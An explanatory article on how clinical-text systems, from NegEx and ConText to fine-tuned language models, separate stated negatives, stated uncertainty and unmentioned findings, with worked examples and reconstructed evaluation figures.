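# Teaching Language Models to Tell a Stated Negative from Missing Information

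## What a record can say about a fact

People now use language models to extract facts from long documents, such as whether a patient had a symptom or whether a company reported a loss. A model may answer "no" because the document denies the fact or because the document doesn't mention it. In the second case, nobody has established that the answer is no. Most of the research on telling these cases apart uses clinical text. An early landmark is NegEx, a short program that Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) described in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*. It was designed to detect whether a hospital doctor had denied a finding, which means a symptom, a disease or anything else the reader is asking about.

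The following note from an emergency department is invented, and later sections return to it:

> 42-year-old man, two days of cough and fever. Temperature 38.6 °C, pulse 96, oxygen saturation 97% on room air. Denies chest pain. Chest X-ray: hazy area at the right base, possible pneumonia. Bloods sent, review in two hours.

Someone reading it with four questions in mind gets four different kinds of answer.

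| Finding | Words in the note | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fever | "fever", "38.6 °C" | stated present |
| Chest pain | "denies chest pain" | stated negative |
| Pneumonia | "possible pneumonia" | stated uncertainty |
| Coughing up blood | none | not mentioned |

### Four states, one of them unlike the rest

"Stated present", "stated negative" and "stated uncertainty" all describe words that a reader can point to in the note. Doubt counts as a statement too. The *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation & Management Services* (1995), US rules on what a doctor's notes of a visit should contain, let doctors enter an unsettled diagnosis as "possible", "probable" or "rule out". The doctor in the example looked at an X-ray, considered pneumonia and left the diagnosis open. "Not mentioned" means that the note contains no such words, which a reader can confirm only by reading all of it.

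"Not mentioned" means the information is missing, so a programmer who codes yes as 1, no as 0 and a blank as 0.5 is wrong to treat it as halfway between the two. For coughing up blood (hemoptysis), a half would also be far too high as an estimate. *Evaluation of the "hemoptysis" item in clinical decision rules* (Bannelier, Gorlicki and colleagues, 2022) pooled 2,968 emergency patients whose doctors thought a blood clot in the lung possible but unlikely, and 38 of them, about 1%, had hemoptysis. A figure like that would be a better starting point for guessing about the man in the note, but it would still be a guess about patients in general, because the note gives no evidence either way.

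Some record systems distinguish a stated negative from missing information. NEMSIS (2025), the US data standard for ambulance services, has one code for "Symptom Not Present" and another for "Not Recorded". Jacobson, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *NEMSIS V3 Pertinent Negatives (PN) and NOT Values (NV) Usage*, define "Not Recorded" as a field that applied to the call but that the crew left blank. The software fills in the code when it exports the record, and the crew should not be able to choose it from a menu. This is sensible, because leaving a field blank does not assert anything. *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support* describes a rule-based program for assessing children's vision that follows the same principle, so an examination with no recorded result produces neither a positive nor a negative fact. The program's developers also declined to guess why an entry was missing,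 because their data did not consistently show whether the examination had been skipped, unavailable or unreliable.

Language models need the same rule in their instructions. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a paper on extracting data from hospital discharge summaries, includes the line `Silence = "not_documented", not "no"` in one of its prompts.

### What is written, what is true, and how sure the reader is

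A doctor could have written the example note about either of two men. One coughed up blood on the way to hospital, but the doctor never asked about it. The other has never coughed up blood. "Not mentioned" is the correct label in both cases because the label describes the note, which is the same for both men. A model that answered "no" would be right about the second man's health by chance, but it would still have mislabeled the note.

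A stated negative in a record can also be false. *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making* (Zakim, Brandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers that 410 patients with chest pain gave in a tablet interview at a Swedish emergency department with what physicians wrote at the same visit. Half of the explicit "no" entries for pain spreading to the jaw or neck belonged to patients who had reported on the tablet that it did spread there. Of the patients whose records put pain in the jaw or neck, 80% denied it on the tablet. The tablet answers can also be wrong, and people may respond differently to a picture of a body than to a hurried question. Still, a program that labels "no radiation to the jaw" as a stated negative has classified the text correctly, whether or not the patient's pain spread there.

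When a record doesn't mention a symptom, the patient may or may not have had it. Of the 410 Swedish records, 224 did not state whether the pain spread. Zakim and colleagues found that doctors leave out positive findings as well as negative ones, so a blank can't safely be read as "no". Of 256 patients who reported central chest pain to the tablet, 120 had records with no usable location for the pain. Cancer charts also omit symptoms that patients report. *Symptom Burden in Long-Term Survivors of Head and Neck Cancer* found that, among survivors who reported a given symptom in a survey, the chart contained it for between 4% and 36%, depending on the symptom, except for pain, which was recorded for 75%. *Making Symptoms Visible*, a study of children with cancer, found lower figures for severe pain. Medical records contained 62.5% of the reports children made in hospital and only 22% of those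 they made from home, partly because the clinical team had not seen the reports in real time.

A record may also say nothing about a symptom because the doctor asked and the patient answered "no". A paediatrician writing in The Hospitalist admits to leaving out most negatives on purpose, to spare colleagues a tedious list. *What is important to the GP in recognizing acute appendicitis in children* likewise reports that doctors are more likely to record findings that are present than findings that are absent. Some negatives are almost never recorded. *The gap between guidelines and clinical practice in cancer-related fatigue management* reviewed studies of how clinicians record tiredness, and in the studies that looked for statements that a patient had no fatigue, no clinical record contained one. A reader of those records could not distinguish patients without fatigue from patients nobody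 had asked. Under some conditions a reader may fairly infer "no" from silence, but the missing entry alone cannot show that those conditions hold.

The reader's confidence is a separate matter. A reader can be certain that the example note contains nothing about hemoptysis while having little idea whether the man has it. "Possible pneumonia" records the doctor's doubt, but a lung specialist looking at the same X-ray might have none. *Sim 3. Testing diagnostic hypotheses*, a teaching text for medical students, explains that a yes or no to a focused question usually just changes the probability of a disease. The man's denial of chest pain, for example, makes a heart attack less likely but does not exclude one. If a model turns "denies chest pain" into "probably no chest pain" because it treats patients' statements as unreliable, it mixes its own confidence into its report of the text, and the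 person receiving the report cannot separate the two.

### One mention, or the whole record

A mention is one place in a text where somebody names a finding. To test NegEx, three physicians read 1,000 sentences and marked each finding as present, absent or ambiguous. Of the 1,235 findings, 728 were labeled present, 343 absent and 164 ambiguous. The physicians had no label for "not mentioned" and didn't need one, because a mention label must be attached to a phrase in the text.

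Each mention of a condition needs its own label because naming a condition in a record is poor evidence that the patient has it. Chapman, Hillert and colleagues, in *Extending the NegEx Lexicon for Multiple Languages*, cite an estimate that doctors negate about half of the conditions they describe in narrative reports. Two mentions of the same condition can also need different labels. One sentence in the NegEx test set described a patient who was under neutropenic precautions (neutropenia is a shortage of certain white blood cells) and two days later no longer had the condition. A physician might correctly mark the first mention present and the second absent. NegEx, which matched words that signal denial to nearby findings, gave one answer per finding per sentence and would have reported only the negative. Chapman and colleagues listed this as a flaw.

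A record-level label is the single status assigned to a finding for a whole document or patient. Suppose a radiologist looks again at the man's X-ray that evening and writes "right lower lobe pneumonia". His record now has two mentions of pneumonia, one labeled uncertain and one labeled present. Both labels are correct, so a record-level label requires a rule for combining them.

"Not mentioned" applies only at this second level, and it depends on how much text the reader searched. Suppose only the ambulance crew's sheet has the words "coughed up blood once". Hemoptysis is then not mentioned in the doctor's note but is stated as present in the record. A model given only the note can correctly answer "not mentioned in this note", but it can't tell whether the rest of the record mentions hemoptysis.

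Converting mentions to records is also the step where missing information most easily becomes a "no" without anybody deciding that it should. A program that labels mentions returns a list, and hemoptysis is not on the list for the example note. When somebody converts the list into a table with one column per finding, the hemoptysis cell needs a value, and zero is the easy choice. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* (Williams, 2021) describes the same habit in research on coded health records. The rules mostly look for a "yes", such as a diagnosis code, and treat its absence as absence of the disease, so they cannot distinguish a disease that doctors looked for and did not find from one that nobody looked for. The paper calls this "hidden missingness". It also separates a "strong no", which rests on good information, from a "weak no", which does not, although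 the two look identical in a finished dataset.

### Why clinicians write negatives down

Doctors cannot list everything a patient does not have, so the negatives they record are mostly pertinent negatives, which are findings whose absence bears on the diagnosis under consideration. Chapman and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any finding or disease that a report explicitly or implicitly describes as absent. The ambulance standard extends it further to include reasons for not giving a drug.

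Medical schools teach the habit as a way of reasoning on paper. In Loyola University Chicago's *Pertinent Positives and Negatives*, an exercise sheet, students list at least three candidate diagnoses and give the evidence for and against each. For a patient with a day of chest pain, the absence of sweating is evidence against a blocked heart artery, and the absence of a rubbing sound on examination is evidence against inflammation around the heart. The negatives show that the writer was considering more than one diagnosis. SIU School of Medicine's *tips for justifying your diagnosis* adds that writing the argument out lets the next doctor follow it at handover and keeps anyone from ordering the same test twice. A doctor who reads "Denies chest pain" in the example note can likewise see that somebody considered the heart and asked about it.

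Doctors also have financial and legal reasons to record negative findings. The *Evaluation and Management Services Guide*, written for US doctors who bill for visits, opens its general principles with the maxim "If it is not documented, it has not been done." The *1997 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* required a doctor claiming a complete review of systems (questions about symptoms, organ by organ) to cover at least ten organ systems. The doctor had to record pertinent negatives individually but could cover the remaining systems with a note that all others were negative.

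That blanket phrase produces stated negatives in bulk, many with little evidence behind them. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, recorded nine emergency doctors in training at work and compared the audio with their notes. The doctors used the blanket phrase in 97 of 177 records. They documented a median of 14 organ systems per patient but had discussed a median of 5. When the phrase was counted as a claim about all 14 systems, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the claims in the notes. Leaving the phrase out raised that only to 54.2%. Nine trainees are a small sample. A symptom that nobody asked about may also well be absent, so these negatives are unsupported rather than false. A model reading the note should still report them as stated negatives and leave the reader to decide whether to believe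 them.

### What each confusion costs

The first case is a program that reads silence as "no". Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, tested a checklist (PERC) for deciding which patients can skip tests for a clot in the lung. The version printed in *AFP Journal Club* has eight questions, including whether the patient is currently coughing up blood (hemoptysis). If the doctor already thinks a clot is unlikely and all eight answers are "no", testing can stop. Suppose the doctor in the example thinks a clot is unlikely, and the man's chart answers the other seven questions with "no". If the program fills the hemoptysis blank with "no", the checklist is complete and he goes home untested. If he is the man from the taxi, he should have been tested under the checklist.

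The danger in this case is modest. Bannelier and colleagues allow a rough estimate of it because they removed the hemoptysis question from PERC, which has the same effect as always answering "no." Among their low-risk patients, 15 had hemoptysis and no other PERC criterion, and one of them (6.6%), a 34-year-old, had a clot. Removing the question therefore raised the number of missed clots from 13 to 14 among 2,908 patients. The researchers concluded that PERC would be safe without the question, though they saw little benefit in removing it. Their result covers only hemoptysis, but a program that fills blanks with "no" will do so for the other seven questions too.

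If the note also includes the words "no coughing blood", but the program misses them and reports "not documented", the checklist is left with seven answers out of eight. A doctor with time will ask the patient again, which takes a minute. A doctor working from the summary alone may order a D-dimer, the blood test that the checklist was designed to avoid. In the same pooled data, 704 of the 2,477 patients who had this test tested positive, but only 87 patients in the whole group turned out to have a clot within three months, so at least seven in eight positive results were false alarms. A positive result usually leads to a CT scan, which exposes the patient to radiation.

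## Finding stated negatives: NegEx and its successors

Doctors write most of their negatives with a few stock words. In "denies chest pain", the word "denies" is a negation cue, and "chest pain" is within its scope, the text the cue applies to. A program that looks for stated negatives has to recognize the cue and the finding, then decide whether the cue applies to the finding. This last step is the hardest to program. Chapman and colleagues gave the example of a chest X-ray that "showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia". "No" applies to the infiltrates (shadows on the lung) but not to the tachycardia (a fast heartbeat).

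In 2001, ordinary search tools ignored words like "no" and "not" as too common to index, so a researcher who searched hospital records for pneumonia also got the patients whose doctors had ruled it out. Some large medical language systems did handle negation, but their rules were too entangled with the rest of the code to reuse elsewhere. NegEx was meant to be a small, separate component that a programmer could add to any system that already marked medical terms.

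### How NegEx works

NegEx processes each sentence independently of the sentences around it. The procedure has five steps, including text preparation.

1. Put each sentence on its own line and delete the punctuation.
2. Mark the medical terms. A string-matching program looks up phrases in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large US catalogue of medical vocabulary, and replaces each one with a code. "The patient denied experiencing chest pain on exertion" becomes "The patient denied experiencing S1459038 on exertion". If a longer and a shorter term both match, the longer one wins.
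3. Set aside false triggers. Ten phrases on the list contain a negating word without denying a finding. One is "gram negative", which describes a class of bacteria, and another is "not rule out".
4. Look for a cue before a marked term, with at most five words between them. A marked term counts as one word, however long it was originally.
5. Look for a cue after a marked term, with the same limit. Only two cues, "declined" and "unlikely", were on this list. The other 23 had to come before the term.

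NegEx labels a term as negated if it matches in step 4 or 5. It labels every other marked term as not negated by default.

The researchers ran NegEx on "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema" (blue skin, swollen fingertips and fluid swelling). "Cyanosis" comes right after "no", and three words separate "no" from "edema", so NegEx correctly labels both as negated. It gives no label to the third finding, "clubbing", evidently because its vocabulary did not include that word. The researchers had limited the vocabulary to UMLS terms for findings and diseases that also appear in ICD-10, the international list of diagnoses.

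NegEx fails differently on "This is not the source of the infection". Four words separate "not" from "infection", which is within the limit, so NegEx labels the infection as absent. The writer meant that the infection came from somewhere else. Changing the limit would not fix this. The same paper gives another pair of sentences, "We did not treat the infection" and "We did not detect an infection". The distance is two words in both, but only the second patient is free of infection. To tell them apart, a program must use the meanings of "treat" and "detect".

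In the example emergency department note, NegEx would label chest pain as "negated". It would label both fever and pneumonia as "not negated", although the doctor measured the fever and only suspected the pneumonia.

### The 2001 test

The test sentences came from discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves the hospital. Two intensive care units in Pittsburgh produced the summaries between 1993 and 1995. Chapman and colleagues read about 1,500 summaries to build their lists of phrases and drew the test sentences from the remaining 560. They picked 500 sentences that contained a phrase on NegEx's lists, or one they suspected of signaling a negative, and 500 that contained none of NegEx's phrases. Physicians labeled the findings. Two of them read each of 200 sentences, and they disagreed about only one term.

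NegEx has only two outputs, so the researchers merged the 728 findings that physicians had marked present with the 164 marked ambiguous, giving 892 findings "not absent" and 343 absent. These totals and the percentages in the paper are enough to rebuild the full table.

| | Physicians: absent | Physicians: not absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NegEx: negated | 267 | 49 | 316 |
| NegEx: not negated | 76 | 843 | 919 |
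| Total | 343 | 892 | 1,235 |

The three headline figures follow from it:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real negatives that NegEx found: 267 / 343 = 77.8%.
- Specificity is the share of the other findings that it correctly left alone: 843 / 892 = 94.5%.
- Precision is the share of NegEx's negatives that were right: 267 / 316 = 84.5%.

Later papers usually combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. For NegEx in this test, F1 works out to 0.81.

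The specificity makes NegEx look better than it was. Of the 892 findings that were not absent, 612 were in sentences without any of its cues, where it could not raise a false alarm. In the half of the test with cues, specificity was 82.5%. Recall also depends on the test's design, because the researchers chose to split it evenly between sentences with and without cues. NegEx missed all 19 of the 343 negatives that were in sentences without a listed cue, but 19 in 343 does not show how often negatives lack such a cue in ordinary notes.

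For comparison, the researchers ran the program their group had been using for two years. It used about half a dozen cues and negated every term from the cue to the end of the sentence. By the same calculation, it found 286 of the 343 negatives, 19 more than NegEx, but raised 132 false alarms to NegEx's 49, and its precision was 68.4%. The paper reports a sensitivity of 88.3% for the older program, but this leaves out negatives in sentences without a cue. Including them lowers the figure to 83.4%, which makes its lead over NegEx in sensitivity about half as large as in the published figures. A user who wants to avoid calling a real disease absent would accept NegEx's lower sensitivity in exchange for fewer false alarms.

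A more elaborate program, Negfinder, came out in the same year. It tags negating words with patterns, then uses a small grammar to determine which terms each word covers. *The BioScope corpus* notes that Negfinder's parser looks only one word ahead and works reliably when the term is near the negating word. The paper also describes a later hybrid by Huang and Lowe that uses full parse trees to reach terms further away. Negfinder's published sensitivity was about 95%, well above NegEx's, though the two were tested on different text. Chapman and colleagues objected mainly that Negfinder was hard to build into an existing system because it had special rules for individual phrases and needed extra software tools, whereas NegEx needed a list of phrases and two patterns.

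### Where the errors came from

The paper reports the precision of each cue, so we can work out how many of the 49 false alarms each one caused. "Versus" caused 16. The researchers had treated it as a negation cue, but doctors use it to weigh one diagnosis against another. "No" was wrong in only 12 of the 157 labels it triggered, while "not" was wrong in 10 of 24, a precision of 58%.

*Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, a larger study by Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues in the same group, suggests that "not" is a lasting problem. Physicians checked 813 findings that the program had marked absent in a sample from 42,160 hospital reports. Overall precision was 97%, but for "not" it was 63%, even though the physicians also accepted "absent" for findings in the patient's past and for ones that might arise in the future. Because of this looser rule, the 97% is not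 comparable with the earlier 84.5%.

NegEx also produced false alarms when it kept counting words after a denial had ended. In "no cyanosis and positive edema", "edema" is close enough to "no" that NegEx negates it. NegEx would make the same mistake on the X-ray sentence at the start of this section if both findings were in the vocabulary, because only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia".

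The 76 misses had more varied causes. Long lists were one. Suppose the doctor in the emergency department had written:

> Denies chest pain, palpitations, sweating, leg swelling, dizziness or hemoptysis.

Six words separate "denies" from "hemoptysis", even when each symptom counts as one word. NegEx would negate the first five symptoms and leave the sixth with the default label, "not negated". A program that used this output would treat the explicit denial of hemoptysis as a report of it. Raising the word limit would fix this sentence but cause NegEx to wrongly negate terms in others.

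Some misses came from wrong guesses about the phrase lists. The researchers had put "no further" among the false triggers, perhaps because "no further bleeding" implies that there was some before. The physicians usually read it to mean that the patient was not bleeding now. Most of the 12 misses for bleeding and the 8 for seizures came from this phrase and two similar ones. In "nephrotic syndrome was ruled out", the cue comes after the term, but the list includes it only as a cue that comes before one.

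The negatives without a cue are harder to fix. All seven misses for hepatitis resembled either "The patient was Hepatitis A negative" or "She received a Hepatitis vaccine". The first is a stated negative in an unusual form, but the second does not deny anything. The physicians inferred from the vaccination that the patient did not have hepatitis, although they had been told to use "absent" only for findings explicitly described that way. NegEx was arguably right not to mark hepatitis as negated in such sentences, but the researchers counted this as an error. Even a carefully made reference standard can therefore contain negatives that are not stated in the text.

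Adding phrases helps up to a point. In the 42,160 reports, seven phrases accounted for 90% of the negations the program found, and "no" alone accounted for about half. The rest were spread across many rare expressions. The larger study could not measure how many negations the program missed, because it checked only findings the program had already marked absent. *BioN∅T* gives a recall of 95.9% and a precision of 93.3% for a later version of NegEx with 272 rules. Performance can still drop sharply on unfamiliar text. According to *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, one evaluation of NegEx on pathology reports found precision from 84% down to 19%, depending on the section of the report.

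NegEx was still widely adopted. *Clinical concept recognition* lists it as a component of MetaMap, a standard program for finding UMLS terms in text, and of the NCBO Annotator, a public web service that does similar work with more than a thousand medical vocabularies.

### ConText: when, and in whom

A finding can be absent from the patient without any negation in the text. "Patient should return if she develops fever" mentions fever only as a future possibility. "The patient's father has a history of CHF" refers to the father's heart failure. NegEx would give both the default label, so a program that treats "not negated" as "present" would assign both conditions to the patient.

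*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to such cases. It classifies each marked condition as affirmed or negated, as recent, historical or hypothetical, and as belonging to the patient or to another person. The first option in each group is the default, and the program changes it only when the condition is in the scope of a suitable trigger, such as "denies", "history" or "mother".

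ConText works through the triggers in a sentence in order. It skips false triggers and by default extends the scope of each real one to the end of the sentence, rather than NegEx's five words. In the long list of denied symptoms above, "denies" would therefore reach the hemoptysis at the end. Certain other words can end the scope early. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", "but" ends the scope of "denies", so only the headache is negated. In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", "patient" ends the scope of "mother", so the chest pain is correctly assigned to the patient. A few triggers have their own scope. "Previous" covers one term, and the heading "Past Medical History" covers its whole section.

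The test used 90 emergency department reports, in which a physician labeled 1,620 mentions of 55 conditions.

| Value | Mentions | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negated | 773 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Historical | 95 | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| Hypothetical | 40 | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| Another person | 8 | 50.0% | 100% |

Better rules explain only part of the jump in negation scores. Chapman and colleagues pointed out that emergency reports may be easier than discharge summaries and that 55 conditions are easier to handle than a broad vocabulary. The program that marked the conditions had also solved some cases in advance, for example by classifying "afebrile" as a negated fever and "pulse rate 75" as a negated fast heartbeat. The researchers did not compare the two kinds of scope on the same text. The last row is very weak evidence because it covers only eight conditions in people other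 than the patient.

Past conditions were hard to identify because doctors use the same words for very different lengths of time. "History" may refer to years of lung disease or a few days of a blocked nose. ConText treated anything that began at least 14 days before the visit as historical, but it looked for numbers, so it could not interpret "the last couple of weeks" in a description of a cough.

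In one of its false alarms for negation, ConText labeled the fever as negated in the sentence "patient does not know if she has a fever". The patient had said she didn't know, and the program turned that stated uncertainty into a "no". The researchers remarked that such cases are hard even for people. A person might hesitate over the right label, though, without concluding that the patient had denied having a fever.

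### Six labels and 21 teams

In 2010 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and i2b2, a US research center, ran a competition on this problem. The organizers marked every medical problem in a set of clinical notes, and each team's program had to choose one of six labels, called assertion statuses, for each mention. *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011) lists how common each label was and how well the best of the 21 teams did on it. The examples in the table are invented.

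| Label | Example | Share of test mentions | Best team's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | "has diabetes" | 70.2% | 95.9% |
| Absent | "denies chest pain" | 19.5% | 94.2% |
| Possible | "possible pneumonia" | 4.8% | 64.3% |
| Hypothetical | "return if you develop a fever" | 3.9% | 88.4% |
| Conditional | "short of breath on stairs" | 0.9% | 26.3% |
| Not the patient | "mother had a stroke" | 0.8% | 82.4% |

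The winning program scored 93.6% overall on a test set of 18,550 mentions. That score mostly reflects the first two rows, which cover nine in ten mentions. A program could misclassify every "conditional" and every "not the patient" mention and lose less than two points.

Nearly all the best entries used machine learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each clue. The output of the older rules became one of these clues. Kim and colleagues gave their program ConText's output along with the words around each problem and the heading of its section. A version using only the contextual clues reached an F1 of 86.6% for "absent". The full version reached 93.6% in the competition and 95.5% after later improvements. Part of the gain came from checking for prefixes such as "un" and "non", since a word like "nontender" contains its own negation cue.

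Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues published a full table of their entry's errors in *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*. Of 3,609 stated negatives, the program missed 288 and labeled 264 of those "present". In 108 of the 264 cases, it had not recognized any cue. In the other 156, it had detected a negation but gave it too little weight to change the label. Missed denials are usually labeled "present" because a mention labeler defaults to that label unless the text indicates otherwise. A table built from the labels usually has the opposite default, so the same pipeline can label a denied finding as present and then record an unmentioned one as absent.

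The six labels also captured less than ConText's three questions, because each mention could have only one label. In "no bleeds or strokes in other family members", the strokes are both negated and attributed to people other than the patient. ConText can record both facts, but the competition's rules gave priority to "not the patient", so the correct answer left out the negation. Clark and colleagues' program labeled eight such mentions "absent", and the scoring counted all eight as errors.

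### What language models added

The 2010 notes are still the standard test. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare NegEx with language models and commercial services. These are the systems' scores for the label "absent".

| System | Score for "absent" |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.975 |
| BioBERT classifier | 0.972 |
| NegEx | 0.897 |
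| GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| AWS Comprehend Medical | 0.788 |
| Azure AI Text Analytics | 0.761 |

The winner was a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, on the competition's labeled notes. BioBERT, an older and much smaller model trained on biomedical text, did almost as well. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, received only a prompt with instructions.

The study's comparison favors NegEx, a list of phrases from 2001, more than it appears to. GPT-4o, a general language model, seemed to do no better than NegEx, but the study scored only the labeled mentions it could match to each system's output. For NegEx, it found a full or partial match for 1,978 of the 2,594 negated mentions. If the other 616 count as misses, NegEx found at most 76% of the negatives, which is close to its 78% in 2001. GPT-4o labeled every mention it received.

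The comparison also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. The license for the notes forbids sending them to cloud services, so the researchers disguised names and medical terms before giving GPT-4o the text. All the researchers worked for John Snow Labs, which sells the systems that scored highest. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what general models can do now. The more reliable result is that a small model trained on a few thousand labeled examples can get nearly all negated mentions right.

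Progress on this label has been modest since 2010. The best team then had an F1 of 94.2%, and the fine-tuned model's 97.5% comes from a smaller test set. According to *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, the available version of the test set lacks the notes from Pittsburgh and has 12,592 problems instead of 18,550. The fine-tuned model also needed far more computation than NegEx. It took about 294 seconds to label 100 mentions on a powerful graphics processor, whereas NegEx took about one second on an ordinary one.

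Cost is one reason some developers still write rules. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) describes a system that converts a patient's hospital notes into a network of facts and gives each fact one of seven assertion labels. A rule-based classifier with 122 trigger patterns, a direct descendant of NegEx and ConText, assigns the labels. For "absent", it reached an F1 of 0.970, finding 49 of 51 stated negatives with one false alarm.

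The evidence for that score is weak. Stinard, who built the system, was the only physician to label the sample of 189 mentions. The classifier had marked nearly nine in ten of all mentions as present, but the sample contained similar numbers marked present and absent. Any denials it missed would be among the mentions marked present, so few of them could have entered the sample.

The rest of the study also gives reason for caution. ClinicalBench is a set of 400 questions about the records of 43 patients, and software generated the original reference answers. When Stinard checked 120 of the questions, 56% of the reference answers were defective, and two outside physicians later found slightly more. Wrong assertion labels were the largest single cause. For example, the classifier treated "history of heart failure" as a resolved condition, but doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition that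 the patient still has.

The study also provides some evidence about whether a strong language model still needs such labels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 110 questions about negated findings. It scored 66% with the network of facts alone, 89% with the network and its assertion labels, and 85.5% when it read all the notes instead. Most of the labels' benefit therefore came from restoring information missing from the unlabeled network. The differences are only suggestive, because an automatic grader scored the answers by looking for words such as "no" and "denies".

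### Why silence has no label

All of these programs start from a term that a person or another program has already found in the text. Chapman and colleagues stated that NegEx cannot find a term's negation if the first program does not mark the term. The 2010 competition gave teams the problems already marked. Kocaman and colleagues' fine-tuned model receives a target phrase with two sentences on either side, because it did worse when it received the whole document. Stinard's seven labels distinguish a relative's disease from a former one, but none means "not mentioned". Given the example note, all of these programs would label fever, chest pain and pneumonia and output nothing about hemoptysis.

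A gap in the output has at least two possible causes, so it can't simply be treated as the missing label. The note may not mention the finding, or the program may have failed to recognize the words for it. NegEx's output omitted "clubbing" although the doctor had explicitly denied it. Similarly, a program whose vocabulary contains "hemoptysis" but not "coughing blood" would miss the denial in "no coughing blood", and its output would be the same as for a note that never mentioned the subject.

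People leave such gaps as well. The physician who labeled the ConText reports had 30 years of experience, but the researchers knew from earlier work that a single physician's main mistake was overlooking conditions in the text. They therefore had him compare his labels with the program's output, and he added 82 conditions, about 5% of the final total. Treating conditions missing from his first pass as "not mentioned" would have been wrong in all 82 cases.

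To report that a text doesn't mention a finding, a program has to start from a list of findings and search the text for each one. Part of Stinard's system does something similar. When a question is about the patient's current state, the system looks up the relevant conditions in its network and returns "Not Found" for any that have no entry. However, the network contains only what the earlier steps extracted from the notes, so a condition marked "Not Found" may still appear in them.

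A grading error in the same study counted failed searches as correct negative answers. Stinard tested a version of the system that had no language model and returned facts directly from the network. For more than 98% of the questions, it found nothing and printed a stock refusal that began "No relevant knowledge graph edges found". The automatic grader treated the word "No" as a negative answer and gave this version 99.1% on the questions about negated findings, the highest score of any version tested. Stinard spotted the error and put this version's real accuracy at zero.

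## Tagging stated uncertainty

NegEx treated "versus" as a negation cue and was wrong every time. In "pneumonia versus bronchitis for her cough", the doctor had not chosen between the two diseases, but NegEx would mark bronchitis as negated and pneumonia as not negated if both were in its vocabulary.

Chapman and colleagues calculated that without "versus" on the list, NegEx's precision would have been 89% instead of 84%. Removing the word would not have captured the doctor's doubt, because both diseases would then have received the default label, "not negated". They concluded that a more complete program would also have to model uncertainty.

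Hedges like "possible", "may" and "versus" show that the writer considered a finding and left it open, which is different from denying it or not mentioning it. If a program drops "possible pneumonia" from the example note, the next doctor won't see that somebody suspected an infection.

### BioScope: the cue and its scope

*The BioScope corpus* describes a collection of more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts, in which linguists marked each negation and hedge by hand. They counted a sentence as speculative if it suggested that something might exist without clearly stating whether it does.

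The linguists marked the shortest phrase that expresses the doubt (the cue) and the longest stretch of text it could apply to (the scope). In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the cue is "raises the question of". Its scope includes cystitis (an inflamed bladder) but not the thickening. A program that deletes the scope therefore keeps the thickening, which is the only finding the sentence states as fact.

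Some hedges contain a negating word. The linguists tagged "cannot be excluded" as a hedge in a sentence about swollen lymph nodes, even though "cannot" would count as a negation elsewhere. Other words are hedges mainly in certain kinds of text. "Or" was a hedge in 98% of its uses in the radiology reports but only 9% in the abstracts. The 98% figure may not hold for other clinical notes, since emergency doctors also use "or" in lists of symptoms that a patient denies.

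Hedges and negations each appeared in 13% to 14% of sentences in the radiology reports. In the 2010 competition's hospital notes, "absent" mentions outnumbered "possible" ones by four to one. Sentences and mentions are different units, but radiologists seem to hedge more than the doctors who wrote those notes.

### CoNLL-2010: a competition in finding hedges

*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) reports on a competition in which 23 teams built hedge detectors. The biology part used BioScope's papers and abstracts for training and 15 new articles for testing. None of the text was clinical.

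| Task | Best F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Find the biology sentences that contain a hedge | 86.4% |
| Find the Wikipedia sentences that contain vague or unsourced wording | 60.2% |
| Mark each hedge in the biology articles with its exact scope | 57.3% |

In the scope task, a program got credit only if the cue and both ends of the scope exactly matched the linguists' marking, so including an extra citation at the end counted as an error. The best F1 for finding the cues alone was 81.3%. The team that won the scope task ranked only eighth at finding cues, which suggests that identifying which words a hedge covers is a separate skill from noticing the hedge.

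Wikipedia was harder partly because its editors object both to expressions of doubt and to phrases like "some people claim", which hide who holds an opinion. The best programs for biology used each cue and its neighboring words, while the best for Wikipedia used all the words in the sentence, ignoring their order. Farkas and colleagues suggest that the biology sentences follow simpler patterns. A hedge detector trained on one kind of writing therefore needs to be tested on another kind before anyone uses it there.

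### FactBank: how certain, which way, and according to whom

BioScope marks where a text expresses doubt, but not how strong the doubt is or whether the text leans towards yes or no. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2012), in *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, place each event in a text on two axes, certainty and polarity. Polarity records whether the text presents the event as happening or not happening. They tested this on FactBank, a collection of news stories with about 9,500 labeled events. The table fills in FactBank's grid with invented clinical examples.

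| Certainty | Positive | Negative | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | "he has pneumonia" | "he does not have pneumonia" | "the radiologist knows whether he has pneumonia" |
| Probable | "he probably has pneumonia" | "he probably does not have pneumonia" | |
| Possible | "he may have pneumonia" | "he may not have pneumonia" | |
| Underspecified | | | "it is unclear whether he has pneumonia" |

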